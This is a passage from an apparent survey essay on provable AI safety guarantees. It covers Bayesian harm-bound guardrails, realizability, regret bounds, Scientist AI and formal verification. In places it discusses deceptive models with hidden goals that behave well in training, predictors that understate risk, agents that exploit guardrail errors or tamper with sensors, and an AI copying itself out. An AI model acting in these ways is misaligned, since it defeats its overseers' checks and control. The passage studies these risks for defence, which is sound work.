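The last row applies to a theory that takes 100 bits to write down, if each extra bit halves the prior. A theory detailed enough to predict how people misuse chemicals would probably take far more bits. Any single theory in the group can block an action, so a very large group is likely to contain one that predicts disaster whatever the firm does. If an unknown rate can be any real number, a smooth prior gives each exact value a probability of zero, and the bound doesn't apply.

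Keeping many theories can help the guardrail prevent sensor tampering. Suppose one theory describes when harm occurs, and another describes when the system's sensors record it. While the sensors work, both theories make the same predictions, so no evidence can separate them. If the sensors fail, the evidence favours the theory about recordings. But with a small enough α, both theories are probably still in the group before the first failure. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the sensors as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

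### The exploding bandit

Cohen and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten visible features, each either present or absent, and a hidden list determined which features increased the reward. The agent started with equal probability on all 1,024 possible hidden lists and updated these probabilities after each reward. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended, so the high rewards the agent sought were also dangerous. Each episode had at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

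One guardrail was given the true list, which is normally hidden. The agent almost never died when this guardrail blocked all but the safest actions, but it died often when the guardrail allowed actions with up to a 10% risk of death. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of dying, so even a perfect estimate of each action's risk doesn't keep the total risk low unless the cutoff is strict.

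For the guardrail that works without i.i.d. data, the results depended heavily on α. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. Taking more risk increased the reward up to a point, but with a 10% cutoff, early deaths eventually reduced it. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like the simple average over theories, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more. The guardrail designed for i.i.d. data was also very cautious, although the data were not i.i.d.

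The true list had a prior of about 0.001, so the theorem gives 95% confidence only if α is below about 0.00005. The proof therefore covers the very cautious settings, but those that earned more reward had little or no guarantee.

A separate test measured how often the estimate was above the true risk. For larger α, this happened much more often than the theorem requires, but mostly for actions that were not very dangerous. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk. A safety case that reported only the overall frequency would hide these failures. The true list was always among the 1,024 candidates, so the experiment does not show what happens when realizability fails.

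### When none of the theories is true

Cohen and colleagues describe a simple case in which the true theory has zero prior probability. A coin is fair, but the prior includes only the theories that it lands heads 90% of the time and that it lands heads 10% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 90% theory by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so one of the two wrong theories has almost all the posterior probability. If the tosses continue forever, the more probable theory never stops changing.

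Suppose heads means harm. A guardrail with an α of 0.0005 keeps only the 10% theory whenever tails are ahead by four or more. It then reports a 10% risk, although the true risk is 50%. After 10,000 tosses, the chance that tails are ahead by at least four is almost one in two.

Cohen and colleagues note that for i.i.d. data, the posterior still concentrates on the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth. But these theories can be badly wrong about harm. If a theory predicts ordinary orders perfectly but misses a disaster that happens once in a million orders, its predictions are still very close to the truth overall.

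Regret bounds can fail in a similar way. The policy described earlier takes a high-loss action while the observations alternate between 0 and 1. In a bandit environment, it takes that action only about twice on average, which is a regret of about 0.002 per round over 1,000 rounds. If the observations always alternate, it takes the action in all 1,000 rounds.

Adding more hypotheses solves this example but not the general problem. *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism* describes a learner that predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s. Its hypotheses cover every sequence a finite-state machine can produce, including the alternating sequence. The actual sequence has a 0 at every position divisible by a square number greater than 1, such as 4 or 9, and a 1 everywhere else. Every fourth digit is therefore 0, but the learner could guess every digit wrongly and still have low regret on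 its own hypotheses, because no finite-state machine produces this sequence for long.

The essay concedes that there is no clear reason for a learner to have this flaw, and that a real failure would probably look different. The example only shows that low regret within a class does not guarantee sensible behaviour outside it. A policy that exactly minimised its expected loss under a suitable prior would avoid some of these mistakes. For instance, if its actions had no effect on its observations under any of its theories, it would never choose an action that is worse than some other action in every outcome. But such a policy is usually too hard to compute, and a deployed AI system does affect what it observes. Infra-Bayesianism, which uses sets of probability distributions as hypotheses, is an attempt to get guarantees when the exact truth is missing from the hypothesis class.

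A less capable system is not necessarily safer in this respect. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy considered a regret bound for an AI that learns its user's beliefs and preferences. The bound holds only if the AI can model them accurately. If the user's beliefs are too complex for it to model, the AI might still be powerful enough to do catastrophic damage without being able to recognize that it shouldn't.

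Kosoy proposed adding a relative guarantee that running the AI would leave the world no worse off than following a fairly safe baseline policy. The guarantee would have to hold even when the AI can't model its user, in which case the AI could follow the baseline. Kosoy thought such a guarantee might be possible but was not sure. An AI can learn how a user would answer a question, but it can't rule out a counterargument that would change the user's mind.

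### Does a best theory have to exist?

The same assumption caused a dispute in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post about an AI that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. The inner alignment problem is the risk that training produces a system with goals of its own, even if the training objective is right. The post's result, like the harm bound, relies on the true theory always remaining among the most probable ones.

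One commenter objected that no realistic hypothesis is right about everything. The post's author replied that there will be a best realistic and harmless hypothesis, and that the argument could be about that one. The commenter answered that assuming a single best hypothesis is itself the realizability assumption, because without it the leading hypothesis can keep changing forever. This can happen in the fair coin example, where both theories are equally close to the truth and following whichever currently leads gives a risk estimate that swings between 10% and 90%.

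Another exchange concerned whether realizability would be enough. A commenter argued that a positive prior on the truth doesn't help if a deceptive model has a higher prior and behaves identically in training. The reply was that Bayesian bounds weaken as the prior on the truth shrinks, so realizability has to mean more than a positive prior. In effect, it lets us treat the real environment as a random draw from the prior. If training environments are also drawn from that prior, a model can't tell training from deployment. The commenter agreed that this stronger assumption would deal with the problem, but seriously doubted that it holds in practice.

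This doubt seems justified. A developer can choose the prior for training, but can't ensure that real cases are drawn from it. Even if the supplier's chemists simulated buyers from all 100 theories, a real buyer could still use a method that none of the theories includes.

### Is checking realizability as hard as checking safety?

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* raises the circularity objection that, in open-ended use, checking realizability is much the same task as checking safety. It adds that the bound has no weaker version for theories that are only approximately right. The note is unsigned and has little authority, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against text written with language models, but its argument doesn't depend on who made it.

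The objection is too strong if taken literally, because a class of theories can contain the truth long before anyone has an accurate model of the world. A class containing every computer program, for example, can express any known scientific theory. Similarly, the halving algorithm can work with 100 experts when one of them is never wrong, even though nobody knows which one.

The prior then becomes the difficulty. A broader class leaves less prior probability for any detailed theory and includes more theories that can block an action. If the supplier uses 100 theories, all of them may be wrong. If it uses every program up to a million bits long, the true theory is more likely to be included, but the guardrail would probably refuse every order. The objection therefore identifies a real problem, even though realizability and safety differ.

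Cohen and colleagues come closest to a reply in the six open problems they end with. They suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong before making a risky decision. Such bounds might not need a single theory that correctly models the whole world. They also want to limit how often the guardrail blocks harmless actions, perhaps by having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour.

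Many of the other problems on the list concern computation. A co-author who introduced the work on the Alignment Forum expected a typical reader there to object that the hard part is obtaining a Bayesian oracle, a system that gives the correct posterior. In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the posterior, and a search would have to find the most cautious plausible theory quickly enough to check each action. Both would make errors, and an agent might learn to propose actions that exploit them. Developers would also have to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into an event with a probability. None of these proposals yet provides a way to check realizability for a deployed system.

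### Could training produce a dangerous predictor?

Yoshua Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* presents the harm bound as part of a larger research programme, which aims to get quantitative safety guarantees from neural networks that estimate Bayesian probabilities. Bengio's research organisation, LawZero, published a safety argument for such a network in mid-2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the danger that the network's errors follow a pattern. For example, a network with a hidden goal might underestimate risk whenever a harmful plan needs approval.

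Scientist AI, the system Bengio and colleagues propose, has a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish facts from claims. For example, the data can record as fact that the Flat Earth Society said something in 2025 without treating what it said as true. They hope this distinction will stop the predictor from imitating people and picking up their goals.

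Training moves the predictor towards the Bayesian posterior for a fixed set of data and never rewards it for the effects of its answers on the world. Developers also must not choose between versions by comparing how they perform once deployed. During deployment, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer. This assumes that withholding is safer, which might not be true for an urgent medical question.

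A predictor counts as dangerous if using it with this guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. The theorem groups predictors into narrow bands with similar training loss and states that, at every step of training,

> probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. C is the largest factor by which training increases this share within a band. After training, the share is therefore at most C × R in every band, so it is also at most C × R overall. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

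Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is simple algebra once C has a limit. If C were a billion in the example, the theorem would allow every trained predictor to be dangerous. The full safety argument therefore depends on several assumptions:

- Dangerous predictors are rare in every loss band when the parameters are random.
- Training does not greatly increase their share in any band at any step, and it cannot produce predictors that had no chance of appearing at the start.
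- The training objective, the updates and the choice of version do not respond to the consequences of using the predictor. In a stricter form, training must treat two predictors alike if they differ only by swapping futures that are equally probable under the prior.
- Training gives enough weight to the questions about harm that the guardrail will ask.
- A guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk within the limit over the whole deployment, even though many individually acceptable answers could add up to a large risk.
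- The prior and the data are neutral, meaning that nobody has chosen them to steer the system towards harm.
- At least one of the causal models the system considers is correct, and every model has a positive prior.

The argument that harmful predictors are rare is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that could harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000.

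This number is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But neural networks often make related errors. A predictor that underestimated the effects of slow emotional manipulation might approve all 10,000 messages because of that one flaw. If 1% of predictors in a band had this flaw, R would be at least 1%. The appendix acknowledges this possibility, since the estimate of rarity can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions where the training loss barely changes.

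The argument that C is small relies on the assumption that nothing in training favours dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the stricter symmetry condition with a counter that moves up or down one step at a time. Published forecasts influence its direction. A predictor that treats up and down symmetrically can't steer the counter to +5 from every starting point, because it would have to pull just as strongly towards −5. But it can steer the counter to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

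Real outcomes may have few useful symmetries of this kind. The causes and effects of an AI system staying on differ from those of it being switched off, so no simple swap turns one future into the other. Bengio and colleagues call the number of available symmetries a critical caveat but do not analyse it. Even with perfect symmetry, training could favour dangerous predictors if they happened to share a feature that lowers the loss quickly.

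The earlier worry about deceptive models applies here too. If a simple program with a hidden goal can predict well until it has a chance to act, such programs might form a large share of the predictors with low loss. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal must eventually cause errors on safety questions, and that the training objective penalises these errors. This would help if training covered those questions well, but the penalty could be tiny if the errors affected only a few rare questions.

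Even if both R and C are small, the theorem measures danger using the posterior, which may differ from the true probabilities. Suppose the training data contain no sign that a solvent can be used to make a weapon. The exact posterior may then assign a very low probability of harm to an order for that solvent, and a predictor that gives the same answer counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, as well as misuse, adversarial questions and agents built around the predictor. These exclusions cover many of the ways a dangerous order could get past the supplier.

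A fallback argument requires no limit on C, so it also applies if C is not small. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the posterior, and its guardrail should become as safe as one using the exact posterior. But the argument does not cover a predictor whose training stops early, as any real training run does.

Researchers could test the claim about rarity by searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but a search that found none would be weaker evidence. Hardly any network with random parameters predicts as well as a trained one, so nobody can draw a large random sample from the low-loss bands and count the dangerous cases.

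## Formal proofs against a model of the world

Formal verification offers another kind of absolute bound. An engineer describes a system and a rule mathematically, then proves, in enough detail for a computer to check every step, that the system can never break the rule. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes using this approach for powerful AI systems and their effects on people. Bengio is one of its 17 co-authors, and the paper counts his research programme as an example of the approach.

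### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier can check each proposed action instead of the network.

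Suppose the chemical supplier wants to ensure that nobody gets more than 500 grams of a certain precursor in a year without a chemist's approval. Its software keeps a running total for each account and approves an order automatically only if the new total would be at most 500 grams. Every total starts the year at zero, and no automatic approval can raise it above 500 grams, so no account can exceed the limit through automatic approvals. This proof covers every possible sequence of orders, including one from a buyer who has read the software's code, whereas a test of 3,000 orders without a failure would only have put the failure rate below 0.1%.

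However, the firm wants to limit what each person receives, and the proof only covers what each account receives. A buyer with three accounts can get 1,500 grams. The theorem is still true, but the model left out the possibility that one person has several accounts. If the firm adds this to the model, the proof fails because the rule is now false. An identity check might repair the proof, but the new version would need a premise about how often the check fails, and only evidence about real fraud can support that premise.

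If a proof rules out every violation inside the model, a real violation can happen only when the world does something the model leaves out. All the remaining doubt is about how often that happens. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least

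> (1 − ε)^n

With an ε of one in a million and 100,000 orders a year, this is about 90%. To reduce the yearly risk to one in ten million, ε would have to be about one in a trillion. Confirming that from experience alone would, by the 3/n rule, take three trillion orders without an error in the model.

### When the object is a program

For software, the model can closely match the real system, because a processor's designers define exactly what each instruction should do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in a collaboration with Theorem, a software verification company.

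The project began with existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library many varied inputs to look for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic turned the expected result of each test into a statement that, for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code). There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so no amount of testing could cover them. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the Rocq proof assistant checked them.

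The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. Where it had to change the code, the proof covers the repaired version, not the copies already in use.

The proofs still depend on several assumptions about how people run the software:

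| Part of the system | What the proofs cover | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The compiled instructions, so they would expose a harmful compiler bug | That they are running the same compiled file |
| Processor | A mathematical model of RISC-V, a type of processor | That the chip matches the model and doesn't malfunction |
| Operating system | A model of Linux with one thread and a fixed amount of memory | That Linux behaves this way, and that their own program doesn't use several threads |
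| Specification | No crashes, memory errors or failed assertions in 239 test programs | That other failures don't matter, and that their own program uses the library as the test does |

The limitation in the first row is significant because most servers and laptops don't have RISC-V processors. Compiling the same source code for another processor produces a different file, which the proof doesn't cover. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V but much more common.

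Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove a more ambitious property of the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes 6.5 million lines of proof about the compiled code of Signal's main library. Among other things, the proofs establish forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read past messages. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. That is a 250th of the length of the proof, but still a lot to read, and a mistake in those lines could make the theorem irrelevant to the real app.

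The bugs that remain in verified software tend to be outside what the proofs cover, as the program lean-zip illustrates. It compresses and extracts files, and its proofs cover the compression and decompression steps. A tester attacked it with Claude and an automatic fuzzing tool, and jmason.ie (2026) quotes the result as no memory errors in the program's own code in 105 million runs. The attack did find two bugs, both outside the proofs. *Who Watches the Watchers*, on kirancodes.me, traces one to the code that reads a ZIP file's header, which had no proofs. That code used the file size stated in the header without checking it, so a false size could make the program request far too much memory. The other bug was in the runtime, the supporting software that every program written in the Lean language relies on.

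Even software can lack the exact definition that a proof needs. According to OpenNET, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and a proof that it follows the semantics of CPython, the standard interpreter. The project then ran both interpreters on 1.7 million randomly generated programs. They agreed on 99.95% of them, and the exceptions were known edge cases. This is good evidence that the formal description of Python is accurate, but it comes from testing rather than proof, and random programs may differ from the ones people write.

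### When the object is a person or a cell

The gap is much wider for claims about people, biology or institutions, where the model is a scientific theory. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal verification works on fully specified systems of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of rules. Even with complete rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting state of the system, such as a person's body, and Dickson thinks this data would be very hard to get.

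Gene synthesis can involve two very different claims. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, this is a claim about software and machinery, much like the 500-gram limit. But a proof that a new sequence is harmless to people would need a model of human biology. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a sceptical talk, compares the science needed for such proofs to a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and notes that researchers still don't know what roughly 40% of human RNA does.

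A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* pointed out the same problem in software. An engineer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, since that proof concerns only what the program does. It's much harder to prove that no series of ordinary messages from the program will ever set off an unknown bug in someone else's database server. The prover would need an exact description of every system the program might contact and every way those systems could fail.

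Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied to Dickson that general relativity and the Standard Model of particle physics do give physicists complete laws for everyday conditions. Other commenters disputed how much this helps. One pointed out that someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water could not predict in detail how it freezes under pressure. In practice, scientists use experiments on the larger system to help choose their approximations. Another commenter defended the physics but said they probably agreed with the sceptics about formal verification.

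The argument about fundamental physics matters less than it seems. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone can't supply. These facts must come from data, so the proof depends on the quality of that data.

### Cautious models and narrow claims

Dalrymple and colleagues mainly suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for every behaviour in the set, so that nobody has to predict people exactly. The 500-gram proof already does this, since it holds whatever orders buyers place. This requires less than realizability in the Bayesian harm bound, because the set has to include what people do but needn't give it the right probability.

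A larger set also makes the specification harder to meet. Suppose a self-driving car's model lets any pedestrian step into the road at any moment. The proof then holds for reckless pedestrians as well as careful ones, but on a street with a narrow pavement the only provably safe speed may be close to zero. If the designers assume that people on the pavement usually stay there, the car can move at a normal speed, but the proof applies only if that assumption is true.

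For driving, Dalrymple and colleagues propose run-time monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold and switch to a backup system when they don't. The backup has fewer rules to satisfy and needs weaker assumptions about the road. This helps if the monitor can detect a failed assumption in time and a safe fallback exists.

Another answer is to prove something narrower. In the exchange with Dickson's critics and supporters, Omohundro said the aim was to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, for example by proving that software has no security holes or that hardware does not leak cryptographic keys. One commenter replied that this would usefully supplement work on making AI systems safe, but that a hostile AI could act outside the protected infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. The narrower aim is much more achievable, but achieving it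 wouldn't bound the total harm an AI system might cause.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give two more general replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, an AI that could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans would need a good model of the world, so such models must be possible. Second, every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. They argue that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to show that a system is safe, then presumably nobody can ensure its safety by any other method either.

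The point about explicit assumptions is right, and they are an advantage when outside experts have to review a safety case. The other points are weaker. A dangerous AI needs to understand the world only well enough for one plan to work, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every plan. Some evidence of safety also doesn't require a detailed model. A clinical trial can show that a drug rarely causes liver damage even if nobody knows how the drug works. However, the result applies only to patients like those in the trial.

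Even with an accurate model of the world, the specification can be wrong. "Harm" has no agreed formal definition, so designers often use something easier to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that optimisation can exploit the difference between that measure and actual harm, just as it can exploit errors in a reward model. If the supplier's specification limited only the weight of each precursor, an AI trying to increase sales could satisfy it while selling one customer several different precursors for the same weapon.

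### What cheaper proofs change

The effort of writing proofs used to be one of the main objections to formal verification, but AI has greatly weakened that objection. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a 350-fold speedup over manual work in verified translation between the proof languages Rocq and Lean.

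People don't have to trust the AI that writes a proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a small checking program rejects any invalid proof, and the AI can then try again. But the checker can't establish whether the theorem is the one the user needed. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. AI can help draft these, but someone still has to compare the draft with what people want and with how the world behaves.

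Proofs that are easy to produce could still strengthen the other guarantees. The supplier's regret bound, for example, applies only if the running software implements the algorithm in the theorem, and a formal proof can now establish much of that. Engineers can also use more realistic models. If they add stolen passwords or delayed database updates to a model, an AI can look for a new proof the same day. Sometimes it will find that the rule is false in the larger model, and the firm will have to redesign the system or collect evidence that the new case is rare.

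Some supporters of the approach now also claim less for it. A newsletter once called "Progress in GSAI" (guaranteed safe AI) changed its name and turned towards computer security. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* explains that the word "guarantee" doesn't suggest "swiss cheese", which means stacking imperfect layers of protection so that each covers holes in the others. A verified server could be one of those layers. It might prevent an AI from copying itself out through a software flaw, but not from persuading an employee to make the copy.

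## Weaker assumptions and tests of assumptions

When a premise is hard to establish, researchers can try to prove the guarantee from a weaker premise, or design a procedure that checks the original premise against data.

### Three ways to relax realizability

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) considers a learner that makes repeated decisions in the physical world. An exact description of that world would be far too large for the learner to use, so realizability in the usual sense is unattainable. The paper lists three ways to relax this requirement.

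One way to weaken the assumption is to add a term to the regret bound that grows with the distance between the real environment and the learner's models. If this term came to 0.1% of all decisions, it would allow the supplier 100 extra errors in 100,000 orders, which is the supplier's entire error limit. Most of these results also need a model that is roughly right in every state, but real approximations tend to work in some situations and fail in others.

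Another way to weaken the assumptions is to let the environment change arbitrarily between episodes, much as Hedge allows any losses in each round. When a learner's actions affect what happens next, this often makes learning impossible with any reasonable amount of data. The tractable cases still require a simple description of what happens within each episode.

Appel and Kosoy develop the remaining way, using robust models. A robust model gives a set of probability distributions for each action instead of just one. For example, a household robot could have precise probabilities for how its own arm moves but only a set of possibilities for what people do, since their reactions to the robot may be hard to predict. Earlier work on robust models mostly trained the learner in a simulator and assumed that reality was within a fixed distance of the simulator. Appel and Kosoy drop both restrictions,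 so their learner can learn directly from the real world.

### Regret against the worst case

An environment is consistent with a robust model if, after every possible history, the outcome of each action follows some distribution in the model's set for that action. The distribution can change over time and can depend on the learner's earlier actions.

Suppose the supplier can check a new customer by requesting documents or by telephoning. A check earns 1 if it settles the order correctly within a day and 0 otherwise. One robust model has these ranges:

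| Action | Probability of success | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents | 60% to 90% | 60% |
| Telephone | 70% to 75% | 70% |

The model's maximin value is the best worst case, which is 70% here. Regret is measured against this value:

> regret = number of rounds × maximin value − expected total reward

Over 1,000 customers, the benchmark is 700 successes, so a learner whose expected total is 690 has a regret of 10. The regret bound must hold in the least favourable environment consistent with the model.

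This benchmark can be undemanding. If requesting documents worked 85% of the time, a learner that telephoned everyone and had 700 successes would have no regret, although requesting documents would have produced 850. But several models can be true at once. If the class also contains a model in which documents work at least 80% of the time, a learner with low regret on every model must get close to 800. Appel and Kosoy avoid the more demanding comparison with the best action in hindsight because regret measured that way must grow exponentially with episode length in some robust problems.

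Maximin regret also has an advantage over ordinary regret in safety arguments, because anyone can calculate the maximin value from the model, while the comparator's loss in ordinary regret is unknown. If the model above is true and regret is at most 50, the supplier can expect at least 650 successes. The relative guarantee then gives an absolute bound, without requiring a precise probability for how customers behave.

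To achieve low regret, the algorithm runs something like a prediction market. Each model has an account that bets against the market's forecasts when they conflict with the model, and the market sets its forecasts so that total wealth never changes. A true model's account grows when the forecasts are far from the model's set. Because the account can never hold more than the total wealth, the forecasts cannot stay far from that set for long. With 100 models and 95% confidence, the forecasts' total error, in a squared measure of distance, is at most about 8.3, however many rounds there are.

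Forecasts can also be too high without contradicting a true model. If the model implies only that an action succeeds at least 70% of the time, a forecast of 90% is consistent with it even when the real rate is 80%. An additional account therefore bets that rewards will be lower than forecast.

For tabular problems, where the states and actions are few enough to list, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound that grows like

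> H√(S³AT)

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of episodes. This leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and assumes rewards scaled so that an episode is worth at most about 1. With ten steps, 20 states and five actions, average regret falls to 0.01 per episode after about 40 billion episodes. The algorithm is also computationally inefficient, and whether a fast one can match its dependence on T is an open question.

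The weaker realizability assumption here still requires at least one model in the class to be consistent with the real environment. If fraudsters reduced the success rate of telephone calls to 40%, for example, the model in the table would be false and the supplier could no longer count on 650 successes. The designer could always satisfy the assumption by including a model that allows every outcome, but that model's maximin value is the worst possible reward, so it guarantees nothing.

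The algorithm partly tests the assumption that the class contains a true model, because it drops any model from its list whose accumulated error passes the limit. It has at most a 5% chance of dropping a true model, so an empty list would be strong evidence that the class never contained one. But a false model can stay on the list if the data never reveal its errors.

### When a partial law is enough

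*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* examines how much protection robust models, which it calls laws, give when no hypothesis describes the whole environment. One test uses the earlier sequence that can defeat a classical learner with finite-state hypotheses. The sequence has a 0 at every position divisible by a square number greater than 1 and a 1 everywhere else.

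A robust learner can use a law that covers only part of the pattern: positions divisible by 4 or 9 contain a 0, and the others can contain anything. Suppose each 1 in the sequence adds 1 to the learner's loss, and each bad action adds another 0.25. A third of all positions are divisible by 4 or 9, so under this law a learner that never takes the bad action loses at most 0.67 per round on average. The actual sequence has a 1 in about 61% of positions, so a learner that always took the bad action would lose about 0.86 per round, 0.19 more than this benchmark. A learner with low regret on this law therefore can't always take the bad action, even though the law leaves two-thirds of the positions unconstrained.

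The protection disappears if the learner's only true law allows a 1 everywhere. The benchmark is then a loss of 1 per round, and a learner that loses 0.86 has no regret. Whenever events turn out better than the worst case, the learner can take bad actions and still have no regret, as long as they add no more loss than the difference.

The essay gives the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. If the weather improves and the agent finds a coin, it does better than its laws led it to expect, and the regret bound no longer guarantees that it will avoid the stove. One proposed repair is to add laws that limit the average loss from everything unrelated to the stove. But the average must be taken over some time frame, and an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck would eventually violate any law with a fixed time frame. A law about the agent's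 whole lifetime could be impossible to test in time. For example, the agent would have to burn its hand for half its life to find out whether the stove then starts turning things to gold.

Choosing the best policy for a given prior doesn't fully solve the problem either. With a contrived prior, an agent following that policy can keep falling for Morse code messages that promise a large reward for a period of disadvantageous actions, even after earlier promises proved false. The essay calls the guarantees "pretty weak" overall, though an improvement on classical theory.

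Kosoy replied in the comments that an agent might touch the stove because it is exploring, which any learner has to do. Kosoy accepted that the regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove for no reason, but thought that a natural algorithm would touch it only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile. Kosoy then proposed a stricter requirement to exclude such pointless touching, but later withdrew the requirement because two laws can both be true while no single policy is optimal for both.

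Kosoy has also defended regret bounds as a minimum standard. On this view, any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the long run for some natural prior. Bayesian regret is the average regret over the hypotheses, weighted by their prior probabilities. Kosoy expects that deep reinforcement learning meets this standard, although nobody can yet describe the right prior or how fast the regret falls.

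This is a good argument that low regret is necessary, since an algorithm that doesn't learn under any natural prior is hardly learning at all. It doesn't show that low regret is sufficient, because the agent that touches the stove can also have low regret. Until somebody identifies the prior and the rate, the supplier can't translate the claim into a specific number of wrong decisions.

### If a computer could simulate the world

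*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) weakens the i.i.d. assumption. It allows the cases to depend on one another in any way, but gives the learner a simulator that generates sequences like the real one.

The learner samples sequences from the simulator and lists every way the rules in its class could label them. It turns each labelling into a candidate rule and runs exponential weights over the candidates, as Hedge does. With an exact simulator, regret grows roughly in proportion to d log T, where d is the VC dimension and T the number of rounds. The theorem assumes that the true labelling rule is in the class, so the regret bound also bounds the number of mistakes.

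The most striking result doesn't require anyone to supply a simulator. If some computer program could generate the cases within a known time limit, the learner can build a universal simulator that gives weight to every such process, and more weight to those with shorter programs. Ignoring a constant factor, the limit on mistakes becomes

> d log T + d × K² × 2^K

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the cases in time. The second term doesn't grow with the number of rounds, so the error rate eventually falls to zero. But for threshold rules and a 10-bit program, this term is already about 100,000, as many as the supplier's orders in a year. For a 100-bit program it is about 10^34. An alternative algorithm replaces K² × 2^K with K, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

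These results show that learning doesn't require independence in principle, but the supplier would find them hard to use. The process has to generate all the cases without reacting to the learner's decisions, but buyers do react. The learner also has to find out the correct label after every round.

If the labels are not realizable, meaning that no threshold rule is perfect, a learner that can only sample whole sequences may have regret proportional to the number of rounds, even with an exact simulator. A stronger simulator, which can continue the sequence seen so far, restores a bound that grows like √(dT). However, continuing a sequence this way is computationally hard for the universal simulator under standard cryptographic assumptions.

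### Betting against exchangeability

A firm that can't weaken an assumption may still be able to test it. For example, a conformal test martingale tests exchangeability while a system is running. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) proposes using it to decide when a model needs retraining.

Each new case gets a score, such as the model's prediction error, and the test computes its rank among all the scores so far as a number between 0 and 1. If the cases are exchangeable, these numbers are independent and evenly spread, with random tie-breaking, so nobody can expect to profit by betting on them. Suppose a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the next number, p, will be above 0.5. The bet multiplies the capital by

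> 1 + (p − 0.5)

which averages 1 when p is evenly spread. If the data shift and new scores keep ranking around 0.9, each case multiplies the capital by 1.4, and it passes 100 after 14 cases. By Ville's inequality, the chance that exchangeable data ever push the capital to 100 is at most 1%. The full procedure divides the capital between betting on high numbers, betting on low numbers and not betting, so the designer doesn't have to know the direction of the shift.

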